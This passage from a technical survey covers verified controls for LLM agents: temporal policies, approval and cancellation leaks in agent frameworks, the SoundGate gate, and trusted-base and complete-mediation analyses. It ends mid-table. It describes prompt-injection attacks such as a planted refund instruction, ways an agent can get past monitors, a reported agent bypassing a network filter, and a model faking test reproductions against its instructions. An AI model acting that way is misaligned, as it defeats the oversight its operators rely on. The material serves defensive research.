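Because Cedar keeps no state, it can't express the payroll rule. It gives the same send request the same answer whether or not the agent has read the file. Around the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), an interpreter evaluates each condition against the history and puts the result into a field of the request, and Cedar then makes the decision. Cedar's proofs therefore cover the decision based on that field, but not the code that fills it in.

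Dogwood's conditions don't work with Cedar's analysis tools, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language. AWS supports Dogwood in AgentCore but doesn't intend the open-source interpreter for production use. Anyone who builds their own system around Dogwood needs a log of authenticated events with trustworthy timestamps.

An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* resembles the payroll rule. It lets an agent sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. Unlike the payroll rule, it doesn't use up the approval, so as written it would also allow a second identical sale within that hour.

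Each rule depends only on events from the current session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session therefore resets any limit on the number of calls. The payroll rule would have the same problem, because a new session would put the monitor back in q0 even if the salaries were still in the agent's context. To prevent this, software that the agent can't influence has to assign the identifiers and keep the same identifier for as long as the agent retains the data.

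### Models generated from existing code

The Cedar team wrote its formal model and its engine as parts of one project. Most existing software has no formal model, and writing one by hand can take experts months. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write TLA+ models from source code, along with invariants the code should satisfy.

Specula connects a model to the code by *trace validation*. The coding agents add logging to the program and run it, and the model checker TLC tests whether the model can reproduce each recorded run. A model that allows everything would pass this test, and coding agents tend to repair a failing model by making it more permissive, so Specula also checks the model against the invariants. In its model of Kudu, a data store, one repair let a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. The model then reproduced the recorded run, but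 TLC found that a delayed message could erase committed entries. The correct repair overwrites entries only when they conflict.

When TLC finds a violation in the finished model, Specula tries to reproduce it in the real program. Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs. Another 48.8% were false alarms, and Specula used the evidence to correct the model or the invariants. Passing trace validation is therefore a much weaker guarantee than refinement.

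Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, in 48 distributed and concurrent systems. The team has reported 89 of them, and developers have confirmed 68. One was a deadlock in libgomp, a library that the GCC compiler uses for parallel programs. A thread could wake up, miss the work waiting for it and go back to sleep. The bug had been there for at least five years, probably because it depends on a particular order of events that ordinary tests rarely produce.

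The team also compared Specula with Claude Code, a coding agent, on five of the systems. All three setups used Claude Opus 4.8.

| Setup | Bugs found | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Specula | 62 | 0 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Code alone | 2 | 5 |

The difference is large, but Specula cost between 4.8 and 37 times as much per system as Claude Code alone, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work. Specula's results also depend heavily on the language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found 10 of the 62 bugs, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it found none. Sonnet also faked six reproductions by putting the running program into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade.

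None of the 48 systems is an agent framework. The method might suit one, because a framework that runs several sessions at once can have similar faults, such as the double payment under a shared spending limit. The process took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of 57 dollars per system, so a team could repeat it after major code changes. Cheng and colleagues say they can't give a formal guarantee, because a generated model may still differ from the code in ways the checks didn't catch.

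## Approval, rejection and cancellation in agent frameworks

The payroll policy only works if the framework stops and waits while a person considers a message. Many agent frameworks have built-in features for this and for cancelling a run or limiting its time. In *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested whether these features stop an agent's actions from taking effect in six widely used frameworks. None passed every test. Khan worked alone and nobody appears to have replicated his measurements, although two later studies of similar controls are relevant to them.

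According to Khan, the names and documentation of these features lead people to assume a contract with four clauses:

1. While a run waits for approval, no effect that needs approval happens.
2. If a person rejects an effect, it never happens.
3. Each effect happens at most once.
4. After someone cancels a run, or its time limit expires, none of its effects happen.

### How parallel branches and restarts break the contract

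Frameworks often run several branches of a workflow at once, and a language model can propose several tool calls in one output. When one branch requires a person's approval, the framework suspends only that branch. Another branch may send a message before the person answers, and a rejection then comes too late to stop that message.

LangGraph, for example, runs a workflow in rounds, running every step that is ready in each round. A request for approval stops the next round from starting but doesn't interrupt the other steps in the current one. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval step. All 577 effects in the same round as the approval step happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval step on its own path.

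The product search described earlier would find a branch that leads from *read* to *send* without an approval step. But a fixed workflow graph doesn't contain the branches that the language model creates by proposing two calls at once.

Some frameworks violate the third clause because they resume a paused step by running it again from the beginning. If the step charges a card before asking for approval, it charges the card again once the person approves. Other frameworks avoid this by saving the results of completed work.

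Cancellation fails for a different reason. A Python program can cancel asynchronous code where that code waits for something, but it can't safely kill a thread that is busy with a blocking call. The framework reports that the run has ended while the thread keeps running and sends its message. A JavaScript program can't interrupt asynchronous code.

### Tests without a language model

Khan first tested the frameworks with *probes*, small programs that give a framework a scripted plan and record when each effect happens. Because the probes don't use a language model, the outcome depends only on the framework. He tested a specific version of each framework, such as LangGraph 1.2.7 and CrewAI 1.15.1, and got the same results in at least three separate environments.

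| Framework | Parallel effect during an approval pause | Effect repeated on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes | no |
| CrewAI | no approval before execution | not tested | yes | reports the timeout only after the effect |
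| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All five frameworks that offer approval before execution let a parallel effect through. These five represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. Khan left CrewAI out of the count because the feature he tested prompts for feedback after a tool has run. In the Python frameworks, the failures after cancellation involved tools running on separate threads. LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside. It seems harsh to blame the frameworks for that result.

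He also tested Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that a program can recover from crashes. Temporal didn't repeat effects when a workflow resumed. But parallel effects still happened while a workflow waited for approval, and some tasks finished after cancellation or a timeout, neither of which Temporal's documentation rules out.

Khan found 13 public reports of similar faults: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None of the parallel-approval reports describes an effect that happened while a person was still deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's own tests.

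### How often a language model triggers the leak

With a language model in charge, the leak needs a triggering plan, in which the model proposes a consequential call and at least one other call in the same output. The probability of a leak is therefore

P(leak) = P(plan) × P(leak | plan).

The first factor depends on the language model and the task, and the second depends on the framework. Khan measured both in LangGraph by running each of three tasks 100 times per language model.

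| Language model | Runs with the triggering plan | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 56 |

Of the 1,200 runs, 215 leaked, including every run with the triggering plan. With GPT-4o, every run with that plan also leaked in LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 121) and LangGraph.js (143 of 143).

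Khan chose three tasks that tend to produce the plan, so the overall rate of 18% doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. On a broader set of ten tasks, GPT-4o produced the plan in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, none of the 71 outputs with a consequential call also contained a harmless lookup. Of GPT-4o's 52 outputs with a consequential call, 9 contained two or more. When a task required two independent effects, such as deploying software and notifying people, GPT-4o proposed both at once in all 500 runs.

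An attacker can also make the model more likely to produce the triggering plan. When Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o produced that plan in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The online service that runs the language model can affect the measurement. Llama 3.3 70B almost never produced the plan through one service but did so in 8% of usable runs through another. The near-zero rate on the first service was not a sign of caution, because when Khan gave Llama only harmless tools through that service, it still never combined two calls in 30 trials, while GPT-4o did so in 12 of 15.

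The value of 1 for P(leak | plan) also depends on how Khan connected the plan to the framework. His test graph has the approval request on one branch and the consequential effect on the other, but the plan he counted pairs a consequential call with harmless lookups. If a developer puts the approval directly in front of the consequential tool, only the lookups should run during the pause, and the consequential action should wait, as the 363 effects behind an approval step did. So the 215 leaks show what happens when people expect one approval to hold back the whole run, not that a refund with its own approval step goes out early.

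### Approved work that never happens

A framework can also fail to carry out an action that a person has approved. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks once with an approval and once with a rejection. CrewAI failed to carry out the approved action in 336 of 672 runs, because after a pause it no longer scheduled the approved step. It blocked the rejected action in all 672 runs. They tested a newer version of CrewAI than Khan did, and a different feature, which attaches a person's feedback to a step in a workflow.

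When two approvals arrived in one reply, Google's ADK carried out only one of the approved actions. Agno, another framework, acted on approvals that were no longer valid. In one test, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the transfer went ahead in all four approved runs.

Deng and colleagues tested 59 public workflows written for the automation tool n8n, and four carried out an action after a person had rejected it. Three never checked the person's answer, and the fourth recorded the status "Approved" on its rejection branch. All four contained an approval step, so they would pass a check that only tests for one, such as Agentproof's simplest human-review check.

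The team also replayed proposed actions in LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK and found no lost approvals. This is consistent with Khan's findings, because the team counted forbidden effects after the person's decision, while Khan's leaks happen before it. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) surveyed the stop controls of several frameworks and agree with Khan that cancelling a run in the OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't stop its synchronous tools, and that CrewAI's human review happens after execution.

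### SoundGate

Khan argues that a framework that runs branches in parallel but pauses only one has three options. It can make the other branches' effects wait, let them through, or check each one with a component that the framework's scheduler doesn't control. His repair, SoundGate, takes the third option, using a separate Rust program to decide whether each effect may go ahead. A wrapper of about 20 lines around each tool submits the effect to this gate and performs it only if the gate returns *release*.

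Each submission contains the run, a *key* that names the effect within that run, and a flag for whether the effect needs approval. The run and key together form the effect's *identity*. The gate keeps separate collections of released identities, rejected identities, pending effects and cancelled runs. It also keeps a list of closed runs so it can delete the details of finished work.

When a tool submits an effect, the gate makes these checks in order:

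1. If the run is cancelled or closed, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this identity, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it as pending.
5. Otherwise, record it as released and reply *release*.

An approval releases a pending effect unless its run is cancelled, and a rejection blocks it permanently. Cancelling a run discards its pending effects. The gate checks for duplicates before it checks for approval. Otherwise, a repeated step could submit an already sent message for approval again, and a second approval would resend it.

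Khan states four properties of the gate, one for each clause of the contract:

- *Hold-until-decided*: the gate doesn't release an effect that needs approval until a person approves it.
- *Reject-cancels*: the gate never releases a rejected effect, even if a tool submits it again.
- *Dedup-on-replay*: the gate releases each identity at most once.
- *Fence-on-cancel*: once a run is cancelled, the gate refuses everything that run submits.

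The first and last properties are narrower than their corresponding clauses. The gate doesn't record that a run is paused, so it immediately releases any effect that lacks the approval flag, even while another effect waits. A tool that receives its release just before a cancellation can still send its message just after.

All four are safety properties, so they don't guarantee that approved work gets done. In its durable mode, the gate saves each release to disk before it replies to the tool. If the gate crashes after saving but before replying, the approved message never goes out, because when the tool tries again, the restarted gate refuses the effect as a duplicate.

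In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every violation he had found in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked when their effects passed through it. It also released all 20 legitimate changes in a small test on τ-bench, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

### A pending payroll message

Suppose the payroll agent has read the file and proposes two external messages at once, one to an accountant and one to a pension provider. The framework runs them on parallel branches. The payroll monitor is in state q1, so the wrapper flags both for approval.

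| Event | Gate's reply | Gate's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Branch A submits the accountant's message | hold | accountant pending |
| Branch B looks up the pension provider's address | none, since lookups bypass the gate | no change |
| Branch B submits the pension message | hold | both pending |
| A person rejects the pension message | refused | accountant pending, pension rejected |
| A person approves the accountant's message | release | accountant released, pension rejected |
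| The framework restarts both steps, which submit their messages again | duplicate; rejected | no change |
| The user cancels the run | none | run cancelled |
| A leftover thread submits a third message | refused | no change |

With no gate and an approval step only in branch A, the pension message could have gone out while the person was still reading the request about the accountant.

The gate has no record of whether the agent has read the file, so it depends on the payroll monitor. If the monitor missed the read, the wrapper would submit both messages without the flag and the gate would release them immediately.

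If the key is a fixed name, such as *accountant-july*, the gate can't check whether the text that goes out is the text the person approved. A key computed from the recipient and the text would fix this. But if the language model words the message slightly differently when the step restarts, the gate treats it as a new effect and requests approval again. The person may then approve a second copy.

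### Why effects that ignore a pause obey the gate

There is an obvious objection to this repair. If effects happen without waiting for the framework's pause, why would they wait for the gate?

The pause instructs the framework's scheduler not to start further steps, but a branch that is already running never checks for it. The gate's check is inside the tool's own code, where the wrapper submits the message, waits for the reply, and contacts the mail server only if the reply is *release*. The wrapper therefore waits for the gate's decision however the scheduler orders the branches, and a branch that runs too early only submits its message early.

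This answer works only for wrapped tools, so the guarantee depends on complete mediation. As a second barrier, Khan ran the Python frameworks in an environment whose only network connection led to the gate. When an unwrapped tool tried to connect elsewhere, the attempt failed with an error.

### Evidence for the gate's logic

It is easy to get the details of the gate wrong when repeated submissions, late decisions and cancellations arrive in different orders, so proving that it follows its four rules is useful, even if the result may seem circular. Khan checked the gate in several ways, some of which examine a model of it and others the code that runs.

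Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Khan used it to prove the safety properties of a model of the gate that mirrors its code line by line and handles one operation at a time. Verus verified 11 items and reported no errors. The proof doesn't cover the standard Rust collections in which the real gate stores its records.

The model checker TLC searched a TLA+ model in which submissions, decisions, cancellations and closures can arrive in any order. It found no violations of three properties: no identity is both released and rejected, no pending identity already has a decision, and a closed run keeps no records of individual effects.

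| Size of the model | Distinct states |
|---|---|
| 2 runs, 2 keys | 729 |
| 3 runs, 3 keys | 804,357 |
| 4 runs, 3 keys | 74,805,201 |

The largest search took about 29 minutes. TLC recognises visited states by a short numerical fingerprint. It estimated a 0.18% chance that two states had the same fingerprint, which could have caused it to skip one of them.

The largest state count, 74,805,201, is less impressive than it looks because it is exactly 93⁴, which is what we would expect if four runs with 93 states each never affected one another. With three keys, a live run can be in 4³ = 64 states, because each effect is new, pending, released or rejected. A cancelled run has no pending effects, which leaves 3³ = 27 states. A closed run has two, depending on whether someone cancelled it first, which brings the total to 93. Adding the fourth run therefore multiplied the number of states by 93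 without adding a new kind of interaction.

Khan used **TLAPS** to remove the size limit, proving that the same three facts form an inductive invariant for any number of runs and keys. TLAPS accepted all 68 steps of the proof.

Loom tests real Rust code by trying every order in which a few threads can interleave. Khan used it on the deployed gate, with two threads competing for the lock that protects its records. Three scenarios passed, including one in which two people decide on the same effect at the same moment. Unlike the Verus, TLC and TLAPS results, these are evidence about the running code, but only for very small cases.

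**Conformance testing** checks whether the code behaves like the Verus model. Khan translated the model into an executable program, ran it alongside the real gate on random sequences of operations, and compared their replies and records after every operation. He found no differences in 12 million operations. For two runs with two keys, he also tried all 20 possible operations in each of the 729 states. These 14,580 comparisons also showed no differences.

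Khan planted five faults in the gate's code to see whether these tests could detect them. The exhaustive comparison caught four and Loom caught the fifth. Khan says the fifth can show up only when a decision races with a cancellation. This is puzzling, because a lock makes the gate handle one operation at a time. If the lock covers each whole operation, the decision and the cancellation can run in only two orders, and the exhaustive comparison should have tried both.

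None of this is a refinement proof, and Khan doesn't claim that it is. He tried to check the code directly with another verifier, Kani, but the standard collections made the search too large.

### What 12 million agreements show

Suppose the gate and the model disagree on a random operation with probability *p*, and that the operations are independent. The chance of no disagreement in *n* operations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05:

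(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With *n* = 12 million, the bound is 2.5 in 10 million, or one disagreement every four million operations. A company that submits a million effects a day could still see one every four days.

The bound applies only to operations drawn as Khan's were, from random sequences over 48 identities. A real framework produces different sequences, and an attacker may look for ones that cause failures. Khan's operations also weren't independent. They came in 200,000 sequences of about 60, and each operation acts on the records left by earlier ones in its sequence. If we count whole sequences instead, the bound is 3/200,000, or 1.5 in 100,000 per sequence.

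The test also ran one operation at a time, so it can't reveal faults that depend on timing between threads. Agreement with the model doesn't help if the model is wrong or if a tool never submits its effect.

### Defects found along the way

Khan's best answer to sceptics is that the checks found real defects, but his paper names different pairs of defects in different places. His discussion of the gate's assumptions lists a mix-up between runs that use the same key and an error in the order of operations when the gate deletes old records.

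Khan describes two more problems in his account of the verification. In the first, a tool could resubmit a pending effect without the approval flag. The gate then released the effect but left the old entry in place, so a later approval could release it again. Khan fixed this by making the gate keep holding any effect that is already pending. In the second, rejecting an effect after its release left it recorded as both released and rejected. The gate now refuses any decision about an effect it has already released.

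The paper doesn't explain how the two pairs of defects relate, so there may have been as many as four. It is also inconsistent about how they were found. Khan writes that ordinary testing had missed the second pair, but he credits randomised tests with finding the double release and model checking with finding only the late rejection. His list of experiments credits conformance testing with finding two unnamed defects.

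The published pseudocode for submissions also does not check whether an effect is already pending, so anyone who rebuilds the gate from it could reintroduce the double release.

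## What must still be trusted

SoundGate can hold back a payroll message only if the tool's wrapper submits it with the right flag, and none of Khan's proofs covers the wrapper. Every other system described so far also depends on software, hardware and people outside its proofs. A fault can make the payroll guarantee *fail open*, letting out a message the rule forbids, or *fail closed*, blocking a message the rule allows.

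### Ten layers beneath the payroll rule

| Layer | Example of a fault | Effect on the payroll rule | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The policy omits a second copy of the payroll file | Reading that copy leaves the monitor in q0 | open |
| Parser and event mapping | An outside address counts as internal | The monitor records no *send* | open |
| Labels on data | The payroll file has no label | Depends on the default label | either way |
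| Tool implementations | The mail tool also copies each message to an outside archive | The copy needs no approval | open |
| Framework runtime | A restart loses the monitor's state | The monitor returns to q0 | open |
| Compiler and prover | The compiler mistranslates the test for an approval | The running program differs from the proved one | either way |
| Operating system and sandbox | A program gains privileges it shouldn't have | It could switch off the monitor | open |
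| Hardware | A memory error changes the stored state | q1 becomes q0, or q0 becomes q1 | either way |
| Person who approves | They approve without reading, or never answer | Salaries go out, or a harmless message waits | open, or closed |
| Language-model provider | The provider leaks the text it receives | Salaries get out without a *send* | open |

Most of these faults can fail open because a component whose faults can only cause wrongful refusals isn't part of the trusted computing base.

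What happens to unlabelled data depends on the system's default. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks who may read the data in an agent's context and how far to trust that data. If a tool's result has no label, the monitor marks it as unknown and lets the agent continue. When a later call depends on the missing label, a function that the operator has registered must supply it, or the monitor refuses the call. It would therefore fail closed on an unlabelled payroll file. *Kairos* treats anything the operator hasn't listed as untrusted, which is cautious, but also as public, so the policy doesn't restrict who may read a payroll file that the operator forgot to list.

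A tool can also do more than its name suggests. One tool in APPA's tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that considers only what the agent has already read would allow this. APPA writes a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its level of trust. It combines two labels by taking the readers they share and the lower level of trust:

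(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

Before a tool call, APPA combines the current label L with the label *d* that the tool's contract declares for the data the tool will read, and checks the recipient against L ∧ *d*. If only payroll staff may read the ledger, an email to the accountant fails this check before the tool reads anything. But the check relies on the contract. If the contract omits the ledger, APPA can examine the tool's actual result only after the email has been sent.

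Lost replies can cause a similar problem. APPA records an effect only when the tool reports success, so if a message goes out but the reply never arrives, a rule that allows one such message will allow a second. SoundGate's durable mode can instead lose an approved message. Kravchenko and colleagues recommend giving each request a key that the receiving service recognises, or comparing the log with what happened outside the system.

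Faults in the operating system can undermine every layer above it. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that could give a program extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade. Kairos reduces its dependence on a shared kernel by running the agent in a *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, but the software that runs the virtual machine must then be trusted too.

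Hardware can protect some secrets even from a compromised operating system. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating-system layer for agents that can keep its signing keys in a protected area of the processor. The company must then trust the processor's design.

A system can block a message by default when the approver doesn't respond. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports a test in which a watchdog program rejected a message that had waited more than half a second for approval. The gate then refused a valid approval that arrived late, and it also refused an approval that lacked authentication. A careless approval is harder to guard against because the gate can't check whether anyone read the message. APPA limits the damage by tying each approval to one exact call and accepting it only once, so a mistaken approval releases only one message.

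A company that rents its language model has to trust the provider with its data, even if the model behaves perfectly. After the agent reads the payroll file, the framework includes the salaries in the model's input, so they leave the company before any *send* event. Kairos treats the connection to the provider as internal, always lets the traffic through, and assumes that the provider does not collude with an attacker. A company can drop this assumption by running the model inside the isolated environment. The provider could also make the model propose harmful tool calls, but the company doesn't have to trust it not to, because the proofs hold whatever tool calls the model proposes.

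### What six systems trust

The table combines what each team says about its trusted base with the assumptions its guarantee needs.

| System | What must work correctly | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SoundGate | The gate's code and libraries, the tool wrappers, the approval flags and keys, the channel for decisions, the approver | Tools without a wrapper; computation that continues inside a cancelled tool |
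| Containment verification | The policy, the relations between model and code, the match between modelled events and real effects, Dafny's verifier and compiler, the code that supplies actions | Faults in the Python runtime, operating system, sandbox and hardware |
| Tether | The host's kernel, system-call tracing, the file layer, the network proxy, the inference of actions, Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime | Kernel exploits and sandbox escapes |
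| Kairos | The isolation layer, the monitor, the host; a provider that doesn't collude | Escape from isolation, covert channels, loss of service, harm from the agent's reply alone |
| APPA | The monitor, the tool contracts and settings, whoever or whatever grants exceptions, the functions that clean, check or label data | Timing channels and faulty external tools |
| AgentKernel | The identity registry, the local security kernel, three adapters, the kernel mechanism that restricts tools, cryptography | Physical attacks, side channels, a compromised host kernel |

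The length of a row is a poor guide to how much must be trusted for each system's guarantee to hold. Kairos lists only a few items, but one of them, "the host", includes an entire operating system. Moon and Varshney leave the Python runtime out of their list, although their guarantee depends on it.

AgentKernel's trusted base includes language models. Zou and colleagues place the logic of all four parts of the design in the base: those that handle identity, incoming content, memory and actions. One language model classifies incoming text as manipulative or harmless, and another judges whether an ambiguous or high-impact action fits the user's goal. Anderson's conditions require a complete analysis, which nobody can do for such a classifier. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who understands the text classifier could find its blind spots.

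Their defence is that ordinary rules decide most actions and that several parties limit the agent's permissions independently:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx.

The agent may do only what the developer, the operator and the current context all permit, so a mistaken operator can't grant more than the developer allowed. But the payroll agent needs permission both to read the file and to send external messages, and intersecting permissions doesn't control the order in which the agent uses them. The payroll rule would need a further check, and if that check were the classifier, the rule would be only as reliable as the classifier. Zou and colleagues have not yet verified AgentKernel's properties mechanically.

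APPA also lets a language model grant exceptions, but only within a written mandate. The model can mistakenly release a call that the mandate covers, but it can't widen the mandate.

Kairos keeps its language-model judge outside the trusted base. Its policy releases an effect if no rule forbids it, the values that steer it (such as the recipient) come from a trusted source, and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It refuses any effect that a rule forbids and *defers* the rest. Deferred file changes go to a staging copy, and deferred requests wait at a proxy while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, the judge first decides whether the request can go out.

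If a web page tells a coding agent to install a script that runs later, Kairos can hold the change, watch what the script tries to do, and discard the change if the script misbehaves. The judge decides only on deferred effects and can't override a refusal. Whatever it decides, every effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before it is released, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. Together these guarantees are called *confinement*.

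Kairos can confine an agent and still release the wrong effects. The paper tests its release decisions by experiment, assuming that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise where its data came from. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and judge, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without Kairos. When the monitor refused every deferred effect, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. On a related benchmark with a weaker agent, 8.8% of attacks succeeded when the attacker kept rewriting the planted instructions. These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the team replaced the virtual machine with an adapter. The experiments therefore test the decisions but not confinement. A company that wants the payroll rule to hold whatever the judge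 decides should write it as an explicit refusal.

### How a useful feature enlarges the base

Under APPA, once the agent has read the payroll file, even a message about lunch would carry the file's restrictions. To avoid this, the agent can start a *child branch*, a copy of the conversation that reads the file and returns only a value of a fixed form, such as yes or no. APPA then discards the branch, and the main conversation can keep its old label if the operator's settings allow it.

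Checking the value's form doesn't establish that the value is true or safe to share. A field with 1,000 possible values can carry about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), enough to reveal a salary to the nearest 100 dollars within a range of 100,000 dollars. Somebody has to decide which values may leave the branch without the file's restrictions, and Kravchenko and colleagues count this decision as part of the trusted base.

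Using GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88% of simulated corporate tasks with branching but only 56.5% without it. Across two benchmarks and three language models, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA. If the runs were independent, the 3/*n* formula would give an upper bound of about 0.23% on the attack success rate. But the runs reuse only 44 task designs, so they are much weaker evidence about new tasks.

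### Complete mediation

A mistake in a label or an event mapping affects the calls that depend on it. If an effect bypasses the monitor, the monitor makes no decision, and every theorem about its decisions remains true even as the payroll data leaves the system. Complete mediation is therefore the most important premise. Moon and Varshney assume it under the name effect exclusivity. Zou and colleagues assume that agents can reach language models, tools and storage only through AgentKernel's adapters, and they make the deployer responsible for ensuring this. Kairos assumes that its file, network and control channels are the only ways out of the virtual machine.

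The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI said an agent in training had got past a network filter.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) offers a way to measure how complete mediation is. It lists 15 *action paths*, the routes by which an agent's decision can become an effect, and eight options for placing a control, one of which is to have none. For each of the 120 combinations, it determines whether the control would check the action. In some combinations, a network block stops the action before any policy applies. In others, the answer depends on how the operator sets up the system.

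| Where the control sits | Paths checked | Paths blocked by other means | Paths that depend on the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gateway for remote tools, other network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, other network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Framework's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Framework's permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
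| Policy engine inside the framework | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

According to this analysis, five of the 15 paths can be checked only by a control in the kernel, so no combination of other controls would cover all 15. The framework's own checks cover the one path that the kernel can't observe. Most of the existing products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the placements with narrower coverage.

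The figures for the framework's checks plus a gateway look too pessimistic. In them, a gateway alone might check three paths, depending on the set-up, but the combination has only one such path. Adding the framework's checks shouldn't stop the gateway from checking the other two.

The guardscope tool first examines a control's source code and predicts which paths the control can check. It then replays a fixed set of 15 actions, without a language model, while a separate sensor in the operating-system kernel records what happens. Before counting a run, it confirms that the control refuses an action it should refuse. Afterwards, it compares the control's log with the sensor's record, because the control has no log entries for actions that never reached it, and its log can look perfect without them.

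The measurements matched the predictions, but the 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the other 11 rest on analysis alone. The list of paths may also be incomplete, because the team built it from existing frameworks in discussion with two language models.

The kernel-level control checked only seven of the 15 actions, far fewer than it potentially could. Such a control can check only operations for which its developers have installed a *hook*, a point where the kernel calls the checking code. The figure of 13 paths is therefore an upper limit on what a kernel-level product might cover. Even a high count wouldn't show that the payroll rule holds, because "checked" means only that the control had a chance to allow or block the action.

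### Ways to secure complete mediation

The easiest method is *wrapper discipline*, in which every tool calls the monitor before it acts, as in SoundGate. The wrapper has the exact details of what the tool is about to do, but somebody has to remember to wrap each tool. A team can reduce this risk by configuring the framework to load only wrapped tools, but code that the agent writes and runs remains outside the wrappers.

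If all network access must go through a gateway, the gateway can apply the policy to messages and uploads, including those from tools without wrappers. It doesn't control local files, and it must interpret each request accurately enough to apply the policy.

A company can also keep passwords and keys where the agent can't reach them. If only the monitored mail tool has the password for the mail server, other programs can't send mail through that server, even if they can connect to it. This protects services that require authentication. Zou and colleagues warn that AgentKernel's mediation is incomplete if the agent keeps its own credentials.

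Operating-system rules apply to any program, whatever its author intended. AgentKernel is designed to compute a list of the files and network addresses a tool may use before the tool starts. It would install this list in the Linux kernel through eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Any program the tool starts would inherit the same restrictions. AgentKernel would need a different mechanism on macOS or Windows because their support for eBPF is limited.

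Running the whole agent in a virtual machine and monitoring the few channels that leave it gives the widest coverage. Kairos does this without changing the agent, so it also works for closed-source agents. It adds little delay, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 per network request. The virtual machine has to confine the agent correctly, and the connection to the language-model provider remains open unless the model also runs inside the virtual machine.

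### Where to enforce the policy

With the narrow interface that Moon and Varshney recommend, the payroll agent's mail tool would have a recipient field. The rule could refer to that field, and a proof could cover every value it might take.

The Kairos team objects that this method covers only declared tools, requires a custom or modified framework, and provides a guarantee that must be re-established after every update. At the boundary of a virtual machine, tool calls, shell commands and agent-written scripts all produce the same kinds of file and network operations, so one monitor can handle them all.

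The monitor can observe an agent's operations but has limited information about what they mean. If all of an office's mail goes through one server, messages to colleagues and to outsiders both appear as connections to that server. To tell them apart, the monitor has to decrypt the traffic and find the recipient, and the code that does this becomes part of the trusted base. *Kairos* calls this missing information a *semantic gap*. Its policy can refer to paths, destinations and values but can't express every rule about tools, so the judge handles the remaining cases. The judge's decisions are tested by experiment rather than guaranteed. A kernel-level monitor has even less information, because it can't link an operation to the tool call that caused it and may also pick up activity from unrelated programs.

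All these teams recommend or accept more than one layer, but they disagree about which layer should provide the guarantee. The answer seems to depend on the agent's tools. If the payroll agent has only three narrow tools, the typed interface can enforce the approval rule. The operating system then needs to enforce only two simpler rules, neither of which requires it to parse messages: only the file-reading tool may open the payroll file, and only the mail tool may contact the mail server.

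For a coding agent with a general shell, the guarantee has to come from enforcement at the system boundary. The company must choose between a coarse policy that blocks useful work and a more permissive one that relies on a fallible judge.

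## Faults found between verified models and running code

Any of the layers beneath the payroll rule could fail. Researchers have documented faults in systems that had a proof, or at least a precise standard. These faults fall into five groups, according to where the formal model and the running system differ.

| Where they come apart | Payroll example | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
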